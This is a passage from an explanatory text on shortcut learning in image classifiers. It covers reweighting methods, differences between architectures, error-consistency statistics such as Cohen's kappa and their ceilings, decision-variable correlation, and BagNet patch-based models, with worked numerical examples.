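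3. Train the large network on batches of 256 pictures. In each batch, divide every weight by the sum of the weights, then multiply each picture's loss by the result.

Suppose a batch has four pictures. Two contain the shortcut, and the small network gives their correct labels a probability of 0.99. It gives the other two 0.6 and 0.5. The weights are 0.01, 0.01, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 0.92. The two shortcut pictures have about 2% of the total weight instead of half, so the large network learns mainly from the other two.

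Dagaev and colleagues tested the method on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In each class, 30% of the training pictures contained a cue. The cue was either a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, different for each class. After ordinary training, the large network did very well when the cue matched the class and badly when the cues were swapped. After reweighted training, it did about equally well with matching cues, swapped cues and no cues.

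As a control, they computed the weights with a second copy of the large network. This worked less well and lowered accuracy even on pictures without the cue. They could correctly tell whether a picture contained the cue more than 90% of the time from the small network's weights, but only about 70% of the time from the large network's, which is no better than always answering "no cue". A large network can also learn the pictures without the cue, and then it gives low weights to both kinds.

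The method needs pictures in which the shortcut is absent or wrong. If every picture contained an equally strong shortcut, the small network would give them all similarly low weights, and dividing by the sum would make the weights roughly equal again.

### False alarms and misses

Dagaev and colleagues do not say how small the gap between the two networks must be to justify a warning. Their results show why a fixed threshold won't work. The gap was 17.9 points on stylised photographs, which contain a planted shortcut, and 8.8 points on ordinary digits, which do not. Any threshold that flagged the stylised photographs would therefore also flag the ordinary digits.

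The rule raises false alarms whenever the intended feature is simple. For example, a linear classifier could tell daytime photographs from night-time ones by their brightness, which isn't a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues respond that the small network's capacity must match the difficulty of the problem. They admit that no simple procedure guarantees a good match and the choice depends on one's beliefs about the world and the task. They would, for instance, be suspicious if a one-layer network successfully classified medical images.

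This advice is reasonable, but the auditor must already know roughly how hard the intended task is. The reweighting experiments show the same difficulty, since the method helped less for pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the small network may have learned real differences between such classes, in which case the method would also give low weights to useful pictures. An auditor could compare the small network's accuracy on a cleaner collection of the same classes, but anyone with such a collection could test the large network on it directly.

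The rule also misses shortcuts that the small network can't represent. For example, suppose the pixels in 32 by 32 pictures vary independently in brightness with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a mark in every class A picture raises one pixel by 2. If the mark is always in the same place, a linear classifier can use that pixel and will almost never be wrong. If the mark can be anywhere, about the best a linear classifier can do is add up all 1,024 pixels. The sum has a standard deviation of √1,024 × 0.25 = 8, and the mark raises it by only 2, so the classifier is right about 55% of the time. A classifier that assigns a picture to class A when any pixel is more than 1.25 above average would be right about 99.9% of the time, and a convolutional network can easily learn to do this.

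If a linear classifier failed on this collection, its failure would therefore wrongly suggest that the collection has no shortcut. The experiments by Dagaev and colleagues didn't test this weakness, because their line and noise patterns never moved. A linear classifier would also miss a shortcut that depends on how pixels combine, such as the ring in the five-pixel example.

### Different architectures and learning rates

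Deep networks also differ in how readily they use the same cue. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white 4-by-4-pixel square to their training images, at a location that depended on the class. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the square and much lower without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least.

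This ranking may depend on the cue, since convolutional networks often use position poorly, as in the star-and-moon pictures. The measure also mixes reliance on the square with weakness at the intended task. A network that could reach only 60% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures even with ideal training would lose about 40 points without the square, however well it had learned the objects.

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added cues based on brightness in a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*. They report that vision transformers made almost no use of the real image features, particularly when they lacked positional encodings, the numbers that record where each piece of the picture came from. Without them, a transformer should have difficulty using a cue that consists only of position, so the result may come mainly from the brightness cue.

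Neither convolutional nor attention-based networks are generally safer, because the ranking can reverse when texture is the cue. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew digits with patterned strokes and tested small networks on conflict images. When the pattern had always matched the digit in training, a convolutional network was right on 3.2% of the conflict images and a network using attention, the main operation in transformers, was right on 48.0%. On simple shapes with a strong texture cue, a convolutional network was right on only 5.6% and a vision transformer on 3.8%.

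Park and colleagues also varied how often the cue matched the class. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 picture and tested on conflict images. In one experiment, they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, either raw pixels or the output of a trained network. In the other, they trained two convolutional networks in full.

| How often the texture matched in training | Linear classifier: correct | Linear classifier: chose the texture's class | Full networks: correct | Full networks: chose the texture's class |
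|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

For the linear classifiers, most of the drop in accuracy came between 75% and 100%, when the last counterexamples disappeared from training. The full networks followed the texture much sooner. But even when the texture had been useless in training, they were right on only 30.5% of the conflict images, so they had learned little about the objects that could compete with it. That training also gave no lasting protection, since accuracy fell from 30.5% to 4.7% after one more pass through data in which the texture was a strong cue.

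The evidence on learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, is contradictory. Suhail and Sethi found that larger learning rates increased reliance on the white square. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across several datasets and network designs. The datasets included coloured digits, with the wrong colour in 2.5% of training pictures, and pictures of stars and moons, with the shape in the wrong quarter of the picture in 10%.

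Barsbey and colleagues explain their result by the effect on the loss of a few conflicting pictures, in which the cue is wrong. Suppose a two-class network follows the cue, and k measures its confidence. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on a picture where the cue is right and ln(1 + eᵏ) on a conflicting one. If 2.5% of the pictures conflict, there are 39 ordinary pictures for each conflicting one. The conflicting pictures then contribute about 10% of the total loss at k = 1 and about 95% at k = 5, where training concentrates on correcting them. Large learning rates make networks confident sooner, which pushes them strongly to abandon the cue. With small learning rates, a network can keep using the cue and memorise the exceptions. In their experiments, final accuracy was strongly correlated with the largest share of the loss that conflicting pictures reached during training.

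The white square always matched the class in Suhail and Sethi's training pictures, so a network that relied on it confidently would never incur a large loss. This may explain the disagreement. Adding a few misplaced squares and varying the learning rate again would test this explanation.

### Why classifiers use a cue they don't need

Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a classifier uses a spurious cue that is sometimes wrong even when the intended feature predicts every label correctly and a linear classifier can use it. This behavior is easy to explain when the intended feature is unreliable or much harder to learn.

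They started with a case in which the problem shouldn't arise. The intended feature x is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background s is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A linear classifier computes wx + vs and answers "cow" if the result is positive. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training picture a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class. A cow on grass requires w + v ≥ 1, and a cow on sand requires w − v ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier ignores the background, however rare cows on sand may be.

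But real pictures vary in how clearly they show the intended feature, and a large group is more likely to include difficult cases. Suppose that x is as low as 0.5 for some cows on grass but at least 2 for the few cows on sand, with camels as the mirror image. Without the background, the classifier needs w = 2 to handle the difficult cows. With it, w = 0.8 and v = 0.6 are enough:

difficult cow on grass: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1

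cow on sand: 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1.

Using the background reduces the sum of the squared weights from 4 to 1, so the max-margin classifier uses it. The classifier gives a difficult cow on sand a score of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2 and classifies it as a camel. If the training set had included even one such cow, the background weight v would have been 0.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify only the conflicting pictures by the intended features, divided by the size needed for all pictures. They prove that, in tasks of this kind with a cue of ±1,

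1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

If the conflicting pictures are few and easy, r is close to 0 and v must be about 1 or more. If they are as demanding as the whole collection, r is 1 and v can't be positive. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that classifying more pictures required larger weights, so a small conflicting group tends to have a low r. They do not explain why, but suspect larger samples contain more rare and difficult pictures.

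A second mechanism, which they call a statistical skew, comes from the way training proceeds. Suppose the background in the four-point example matches the animal with probability p. The first training step changes w in proportion to 1 and v in proportion to 2p − 1, so with p = 0.9 the background gets 80% as much weight as the animal. (For any linear classifier that starts from zero with equally common classes, this first step points along μA − μB, the weights of the template classifier.) Later steps shrink the background's relative weight roughly in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so its value after 1,000 steps halves only after about a million. In practice, training stops long before the background's influence disappears.

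The proofs cover only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the statistical skew in deep networks. They made two copies of each picture, one with a matching cue and one with a conflicting cue. They then built a second training set by duplicating the matching copies until there were ten for each conflicting one. Duplicates don't change which weights can classify the pictures, so they add no geometric skew. Still, a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the cue after training on the second set than on the first.

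## Whether two classifiers make the same mistakes

Without a planted cue, researchers may have only a deep network, a simple classifier and a set of test images. The two classifiers' accuracies don't show whether they get the same images wrong. If each misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, they may miss the same 100 or have no mistakes in common.

### Correcting for chance

Accurate classifiers often agree by chance, so counting how often two of them are both right or both wrong is not enough to show whether they make the same mistakes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time still agree on 90.5% of the images if their errors are unrelated.

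Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's κ (kappa), a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree. Suppose the classifiers have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both are wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement is therefore

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

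If O is the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (O − E)/(1 − E).

A κ of 0 means the classifiers agree as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A negative κ means they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

Suppose a network and a template classifier label 1,000 images with these results:

| | Template right | Template wrong | Total |
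|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 570 | 330 | 900 |
| Network wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The template misclassifies 40% of all images. If the two classifiers made errors independently, it would misclassify about 40 of the 100 images the network gets wrong, but it misclassifies 70. The observed agreement is (570 + 70)/1,000 = 0.64 and the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so κ = 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14.

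### Why a weak baseline can't score high

Given how many errors each classifier made, a κ of 0.14 is about half the highest value possible. If the template had missed every image that the network missed, the two would have shared 100 errors and 600 correct answers. Agreement would have been 0.70, and κ would have been 0.12/0.42, or 0.29.

In general, any difference in accuracy forces the classifiers to disagree on at least that share of the images. Geirhos and colleagues show that O can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, which means that κ can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|/(1 − E). For a network with 90% accuracy, the ceiling falls quickly as the simple classifier gets worse:

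| Accuracy of the simple classifier | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.62 |
| 60% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.09 |

Noyan's eight-pixel classifier classified 49% of the PlantVillage pictures correctly. Its κ with a network that is 98% accurate could not exceed 0.04, even if the background caused all of the network's errors. The star-and-moon pictures with random positions suit this comparison much better, because the quarter rule and the fully connected network both score about 50%, so κ can reach almost 1. Models that classify small patches of a picture and add up the results also suit it better than templates do, because their accuracy is closer to a deep network's.

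*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ with a model in which one classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random fraction of the images, and its results on the rest are unrelated. If the two have equal accuracy, κ is the fraction copied. If their accuracies differ, the fraction also depends on which one does the copying. In the example, κ would be 0.14 if the network copied an eighth of its results from the template, or if the template copied a third of its results from the network. The same κ can therefore fit quite different accounts of how much the two have in common.

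### Finer checks on the errors

For a weak baseline, the share of the network's errors that the baseline also makes is easier to interpret than κ, because it can reach 100%. Here the share is 70%, compared with the baseline's error rate of 40% on all images. This comparison is needed because a baseline that was nearly always wrong would share nearly all of any network's errors.

The network was right on 330 of the 400 images that the template missed, so the template's rule can be at most part of how the network classifies images.

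Another check is whether both classifiers choose the same wrong class, which κ does not measure. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) compares this to two students who keep choosing the same wrong options in a test and may therefore share a misunderstanding. It proposes misclassification agreement, which applies the chance correction to the classifiers' answers on the images both get wrong. Suppose the network and the template give the same wrong answer on 42 of their 70 shared errors, or 60%. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over the same five classes, they would agree 20% of the time by chance, and the measure is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

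This check is useless with only two classes, because each image has only one possible wrong answer. With more classes, classifiers that rely on different cues can still make the same mistake because two classes look alike. Many classifiers will call a wolf a husky, for example, and the chance correction doesn't account for this. Some answers scored as errors are also correct. ImageNet has a class "tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, as well as a class for African elephants. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) accepts "tusker" as a correct answer for an African elephant, but ordinary scoring counts it as an error, so two classifiers that both give this answer seem to share a mistake.

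If we suspect a particular shortcut, we can predict which wrong answer the two classifiers should share. For example, if both rely on grass to recognize cows, both should call other animals on grass "cow".

### Networks compared with people

Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with ten people. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as "dog" or "car". The pictures were line drawings, black silhouettes, and conflict images, in which the shape and texture belonged to different categories. On the conflict images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape. They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates.

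| Pair, on conflict images | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Among the standard networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest κ, 0.793, although they differ in depth and wiring. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks use fairly similar strategies and that people very likely use a different one. They note that a high κ is necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For example, two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same sorted list.

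The low κ values between networks and people are less informative than they look because the accuracies were so far apart. On the conflict images, people averaged 77.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 18%, which limits κ to about 0.12. ResNet-50 reached more than half of that maximum. Pairs of people had much more similar accuracies, so their κ could have reached about 0.75 on average, but it was 0.331, less than half the maximum. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and the networks 23%, so the maximum for a typical network-person pair was only about 0.08. The accuracies alone show that the networks handled these drawings very differently from people, and κ adds little.

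The same problem affects a result about training. A network trained to prefer shape went by shape in 81.4% of its decisions on conflict images and had a κ of 0.195 with people. Another network went by shape in 20.5% of its decisions and had a κ of 0.066. Geirhos and colleagues take this to mean that networks which use shape make more human-like errors. But a network that goes by shape more often is also right more often on these images, which raises the highest κ it can reach.

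### Images that are easy or hard for every model

Shared difficulty can explain the high κ values between networks, but a ceiling can't. Meding and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, changing one setting at a time, such as the design, the learning rate, the order of the training pictures or the random starting weights. Whatever they changed, κ with the original network was around 0.7. Even changing the design had about the same effect as random variation in how the hardware did its arithmetic.

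Thirteen of these networks, with an average accuracy of 69%, all got the same 48.2% of the test pictures right and the same 14.3% wrong. If their errors on the remaining 37.5% were unrelated, two such networks would still have a κ of about 0.57, so most of the 0.7 could come from pictures that all the networks got right or all got wrong.

This calculation doesn't show why the networks agreed on those pictures. Some pictures may be hard for any classifier, but networks trained on the same collection may also have learned the same shortcut. Meding and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. They showed people pairs of pictures, one that networks always labelled correctly and one that networks always mislabelled, and people could tell which was which 81% of the time. In a second experiment, network accuracy averaged 64% on pictures where people saw a clear main object and 37%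 where they saw none. It averaged 61% on objects shown in a normal way and 34% on objects shown in a very odd way. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the pattern.

Their other evidence is weaker. κ dropped once they removed the easiest and hardest pictures, but removing pictures on which all models agree tends to lower agreement by construction. With only two models, it would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues respond, correctly, that two of their models could still have agreed on the remaining pictures, but the selection still pushes κ down.

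Shared difficulty could also account for the whole result in the worked example. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 images are blurred, that both classifiers do worse on blurred images, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated:

| Images | Number | Network's errors | Template's errors | Shared errors expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 200 | 80 | 160 | 64 |
| Sharp | 800 | 20 | 240 | 6 |
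| All | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 70 |

The two classifiers share 70 errors and κ is 0.14, although they have no cue in common. When computed separately for the blurred and sharp images, κ is 0 in each group.

### How uncertain κ is

A few images can change κ noticeably, particularly when one classifier makes few errors. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw as many images as the test contained, with replacement, and compute κ again. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval.

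For the worked example, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.10 to 0.19. With the same proportions but only 160 images, the number of line drawings each person saw in the 2020 experiments, the interval would be about 0.03 to 0.26, which covers most of the range from chance to the ceiling of 0.29. Klein and colleagues simulated a true κ of 0.5 and found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images.

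They then reanalysed a later study that had compared 52 networks with people on photographs distorted in 17 different ways. People still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. But in the ranking of the networks by their κ with people, each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The same was true of Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to primate brains and behaviour. On its measure of error consistency, one network came first, but any of the other nine in the top ten could have been second. (Klein and colleagues had to estimate these intervals from their copying model, because Brain-Score does not store the networks' individual answers.)

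κ is also hard to estimate for very accurate networks. If one classifier makes no errors, κ is 0 however often the other one errs, and a nearly perfect classifier will often make no errors on a small sample. The estimate then tends to be too low. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Many of the networks in audits of PlantVillage or MNIST are far above 90%, so an auditor would need harder pictures or a much larger test set.

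Bootstrapping the images also leaves out the variation between training runs. A network trained again from different random weights will make somewhat different mistakes, and the only way to measure how much this changes κ is to retrain the network.

### Comparing scores instead of answers

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that κ depends on two things besides which images two classifiers find hard, one of which is the gap between their accuracies. They show that if the accuracies differ by d, κ can be at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.45 for a gap of 30 percentage points.

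A shared preference for certain answers can also raise κ. If two networks classify pictures from 16 equally common categories and both always answer "knife", both are right on every knife and wrong on everything else. κ is then 1, even though neither network distinguishes any picture from any other.

Qian and colleagues found a milder form of this in the 2020 data. The networks gave probabilities for ImageNet's thousand classes, and the researchers had averaged these to get probabilities for the 16 categories. On line drawings, this averaging strongly favored some categories. When Qian and colleagues trained a logistic regression to choose the category instead, the very high values of κ between networks disappeared.

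Their alternative, decision-variable correlation, compares the scores behind the answers:

1. Take images of two classes and reduce each classifier's features to 25 principal components.
2. Use Fisher's discriminant to turn these into one score per image, which is high for one class and low for the other.
3. Correlate the two classifiers' scores across the images of a single class.
4. Repeat this for the other class and for every other pair of classes, and average the results.

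The correlation is measured within one class at a time. Any two accurate classifiers will give dogs high scores and cats low ones, so their scores would correlate across the two classes even if they made different mistakes. The correlation within a class shows whether they also give the same dogs unusually low scores. Moving a classifier's threshold changes its answers and accuracy but not its scores, so a shared preference for one answer doesn't affect the correlation.

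Qian and colleagues applied the method to 43 networks and to recordings from the visual areas of two macaques looking at 3,200 pictures. The correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. When logistic regression chose the answers, κ on the same pictures was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.23 between networks and 0.13 between networks and monkeys. The networks still resembled the monkeys less than the monkeys resembled each other, but the networks were no longer unusually similar to one another.

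The method suits template classifiers well because a template already computes a score, (μA − μB)·x. In the worked example, if there are two classes with equal error rates and the scores are normally distributed within each class, a κ of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. If the two classifiers ranked the images of each class identically, the correlation would be 1, but κ would be only 0.29.

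However, decision-variable correlation does nothing about shared difficulty. A blurred dog is likely to get a less dog-like score from both classifiers, which raises the correlation whether or not they use the same cue. The method also needs scores or internal features, which the owner of a commercial network may not release. And because Qian and colleagues fit a new discriminant to the features, their result describes the information that a network makes available, which may differ from what its own final layer uses. (Another option is to measure, in bits, how much of a network's answers a linear model accounts for.)

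### Errors on telescope images

Astronomers compared the errors of simple and deep classifiers before κ became common for this purpose. Gieseke, Bloemen and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Transient Candidate Vetting in Large-Scale Surveys*, used images from a supernova search. Software subtracts an old image of the sky from a new one and flags anything left over. Most of what it flags is "bogus", caused, for example, by a bad alignment or a cosmic ray hitting the detector, and a classifier has to pick out the real sources.

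The baseline was a random forest that used several dozen named measurements, such as the brightness of the source, its elongation and the distance to its nearest neighbour. The networks received 30-by-30-pixel cut-outs of the pictures. On a test set of 1,942 bogus and 227 real examples, the forest made 34 errors and the best network made 14.

Gieseke and colleagues report that the two sets of errors differed slightly, and that the network got at least one example wrong that the forest got right. This is not surprising, because the forest's measurements included some that the cut-outs did not contain, such as the position of the source in the full picture.

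They don't report how many errors the two classifiers shared, and without that number the comparison gives little evidence about whether the classifiers use a common strategy. The classifiers may have shared anywhere from 0 to 13 errors, which corresponds to a κ between about −0.01 and 0.54. Only about 0.2 shared errors would be expected by chance (34 × 14/2,169), so even two or three would have been well above chance.

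Several of the images of real sources that the network missed showed the same object on different nights. These errors are not independent, so a bootstrap should resample whole objects, because resampling individual images would give too narrow an interval. Gieseke and colleagues also combined the forest with two of the networks, which reduced errors slightly, but they considered the test set too small to claim a real improvement.

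Blacking out small squares of the pictures gave more direct evidence about what a network used. For a simpler network with one convolutional layer, covering the centre of a real source caused mistakes, while covering the edges had little or no effect. This suggests that the network relied on the source in the centre, as it should, and not on something in the surrounding sky.

### Controls for an error comparison

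An error comparison should report how many images both classifiers get right, both get wrong, only the first gets right, and only the second gets right. Readers can compute the ceiling and the other measures from these four counts. The most important control is a second deep network with about the same accuracy as the first but no opportunity to learn the suspected shortcut, for instance because the backgrounds in its training images were swapped at random. This control shows how many shared errors to expect from difficulty alone.

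Suppose this second network also makes 100 errors on the 1,000 images. If it shares 70 of them with the template, the first network's 70 shared errors are no evidence of a shortcut. If it shares only 45, the first network has 25 more errors in common with the template than image difficulty would explain. A bootstrap that draws the same images for both networks can show whether a difference of that size is likely to be due to chance.

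If there are no training pictures without the shortcut, a second network trained on the ordinary collection can still help, but the result is harder to interpret because the second network may have learned the same shortcut, which would make its errors overlap with the template's. It is still informative if the first network shares more errors with the template than the second does, but if it doesn't, the two networks may rely on the shortcut equally.

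The template also needs a control, which can be another simple classifier that has the same accuracy but uses a different cue, such as the centre of the picture instead of the border. If the network shares as many errors with this classifier as with the template, the overlap isn't specific to the border.

The choice of test images matters too. A template that always follows the shortcut gets every conflict image wrong, so on conflict images alone κ is 0 whatever the network does. A better test set contains each picture twice, once with the cue that matches its class and once with the cue of another class. The template is then right on exactly half of the images, which is also the condition under which Klein and colleagues found that κ equals the fraction of results copied from the reference. E is 0.5, and the formula reduces to

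κ = (network's accuracy with matching cues) − (network's accuracy with conflicting cues).

A network that is right on 95% of the matching versions and 80% of the conflicting ones has a κ of 0.15 with the template. Shared difficulty can't produce this result because the two versions differ only in the cue, so here κ measures how much the network relies on the cue.

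## Transparent decision rules on learned features

Templates and eight-pixel rules are easy to inspect, but they are so much less accurate than deep networks that comparing errors often reveals little. One compromise is to compute a picture's features with a deep network, then use a simple rule to assign a label from those features.

Most classification networks already come close to using a transparent decision rule on learned features. Their layers turn a picture x into a list of features f(x), and a final linear layer gives each class the score w·f(x) plus a constant, with different weights w for each class. The network picks the class with the highest score. In ResNet-50, f(x) has 2,048 entries, so the final layer needs about two million weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to read. Researchers have made this last step readable by scoring one small patch of the picture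 at a time, by keeping only a few features per class, or by looking up the training pictures with the most similar features.

The features themselves stay opaque in all of these methods. A researcher can see how much a patch of grass raised the score for "cow", but not how the network computed that amount from the patch's pixels.

### BagNet

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) modified ResNet-50 so that each feature depends on only a small square of the image. They replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which limits the square to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version. The whole image is 224 pixels across, so even the largest square covers only about 2% of it.

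For each class, a linear layer turns the features of patch i into a number eᵢ, the evidence for that class. The score of the class is the average over all n patches:

score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

Each patch therefore contributes eᵢ/n regardless of the rest of the image, and the order of the patches does not matter. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle does. They call the model BagNet, after the older "bag-of-features" methods, which counted small visual elements and ignored their positions.

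Colouring each position by its evidence for a class gives a heatmap of the decision. The arithmetic is exact, but the heatmap of one class can still mislead. Suppose a picture has 100 patches. Ten lie on a cow, and each gives 5 points to "cow" and 4 to "horse". Sixty lie on grass, and each gives 1 point to "cow" and 0.5 to "horse". The rest give none. Averaged over all patches, "cow" wins by 1.1 to 0.7, and the animal stands out in its heatmap. But the animal supplies only 0.1 of the 0.4-point margin, and the grass supplies 0.3. Brendel and Bethge judged from ten heatmaps that BagNets largely ignore backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer. Weak evidence spread over many patches is easy to miss in such heatmaps, and comparing those of the two leading classes would be a better check.

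BagNet is far more accurate than the reference classifiers in earlier sections. With 33-pixel patches, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel patches, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, while the best of the older bag-of-features methods had reached about 75%. By this measure, small patches are enough to predict most ImageNet labels without any information about how the patches are arranged.

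The patches with the most evidence for a class also show which cues a BagNet uses. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up as a trophy. For book jackets they mainly showed text, which led to confusion with T-shirts and websites. Brendel and Bethge also examined pictures that both BagNet and VGG-16 had misclassified. In one, "Granny Smith" (the apple) scored higher than the correct label, "cleaver", and BagNet's strongest patches lay on the edges of green cucumber pieces. These patches explain BagNet's mistake but only suggest why VGG-16 also misclassified the picture.

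### Comparing BagNets with standard networks

Brendel and Bethge made several comparisons to test whether standard networks make decisions in a similar way to BagNets. The class scores of VGG-16 correlated with those of BagNets at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint, since the correlation does not show how either network reaches its scores.

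A BagNet's output doesn't depend on where the patches are, so Brendel and Bethge tested whether VGG-16 also tolerates scrambling. Cutting a picture into tiles would create new patches along the cuts, so they used a texture-synthesis method that generates a new picture with similar hidden-layer statistics but a scrambled layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the method preserves statistics that a network computes, which may not be the ones people need. The method also fails for ResNets and DenseNets, so there is no equivalent result for these deeper networks.

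Another test concerned interactions between parts of a picture. Let Dᵢ be the fall in a class's score when a researcher masks patch i alone, and D the fall when the researcher masks all the chosen patches together. In a BagNet,

D = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …,

provided that the masked patches are far enough apart. A network that recognised a bicycle only when it found both a wheel and a frame would break this rule. If masking either part removed 3 points of evidence, masking both would also remove 3, not 6. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each picture and correlated D with the sum of the separate effects. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Even a high correlation doesn't rule out interactions, since it would be perfect if D were always exactly half the sum.

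They also compared accuracy by class and found that BagNet and standard networks did well or poorly on mostly the same classes. This is weaker evidence than κ, which compares errors image by image.

The BagNet paper tested patch sensitivity by using BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of a picture to hide from other networks. It masked the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the picture, and measured how much probability the tested network still assigned to its original answer. It then repeated the test with four methods that compute heatmaps from inside the tested network, of which DeepLIFT was the best.

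| Network tested | Probability left, squares chosen by 17-pixel BagNet | Probability left, squares chosen by DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

BagNet's heatmaps located influential squares better than DeepLIFT did, although they used no information about the tested network. Because the test altered the picture itself, it shows that the other networks are sensitive to the same places, but not that they combine the evidence in the same way. Hiding an animal's eyes and legs would impair both a classifier that uses their arrangement and one that only adds up the evidence from each part.

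Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow "at least in part a similar bag-of-feature strategy". The evidence supports this fairly well for VGG-16 and less well for the deeper networks, which showed stronger interactions and withstood masking better. They go further in the abstract and suggest that deep networks improved on the older methods mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. The more accurate standard networks resembled BagNets less, which counts against this suggestion.

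### The same patches in a different arrangement

If a network only adds up local evidence, rearranging large pieces of a picture should hardly change its answer. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of generated pictures. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to look like, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores a point only if it labels both correctly. A rule that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and score nothing, apart from effects at the seams between pieces. Random guessing among the nine categories would get an average of 1 pair in 81 right.

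BagNets scored close to chance, as expected. The other models' scores varied widely, even when their ImageNet accuracy was similar. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 23.6% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with captions, got 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were 76.4% and 75.0%.

Doshi and colleagues also altered the attention inside DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that got 61.1% of the pairs right. Transformers use attention to combine information from different squares of the picture. The score dropped sharply when they limited each square in a middle layer to its near neighbours, but hardly changed when they blocked the near neighbours and left the distant squares available. DINOv2 therefore needs long-range comparisons for this task, which a BagNet can't make.

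These results rule out a bag of small patches as a general account of image networks. They don't show how much the networks use arrangement on ordinary photographs, where local features may be enough. The test pictures imitate black paintings on a grey background, so a low score may also be due to the unfamiliar style.

### Texture or local shape

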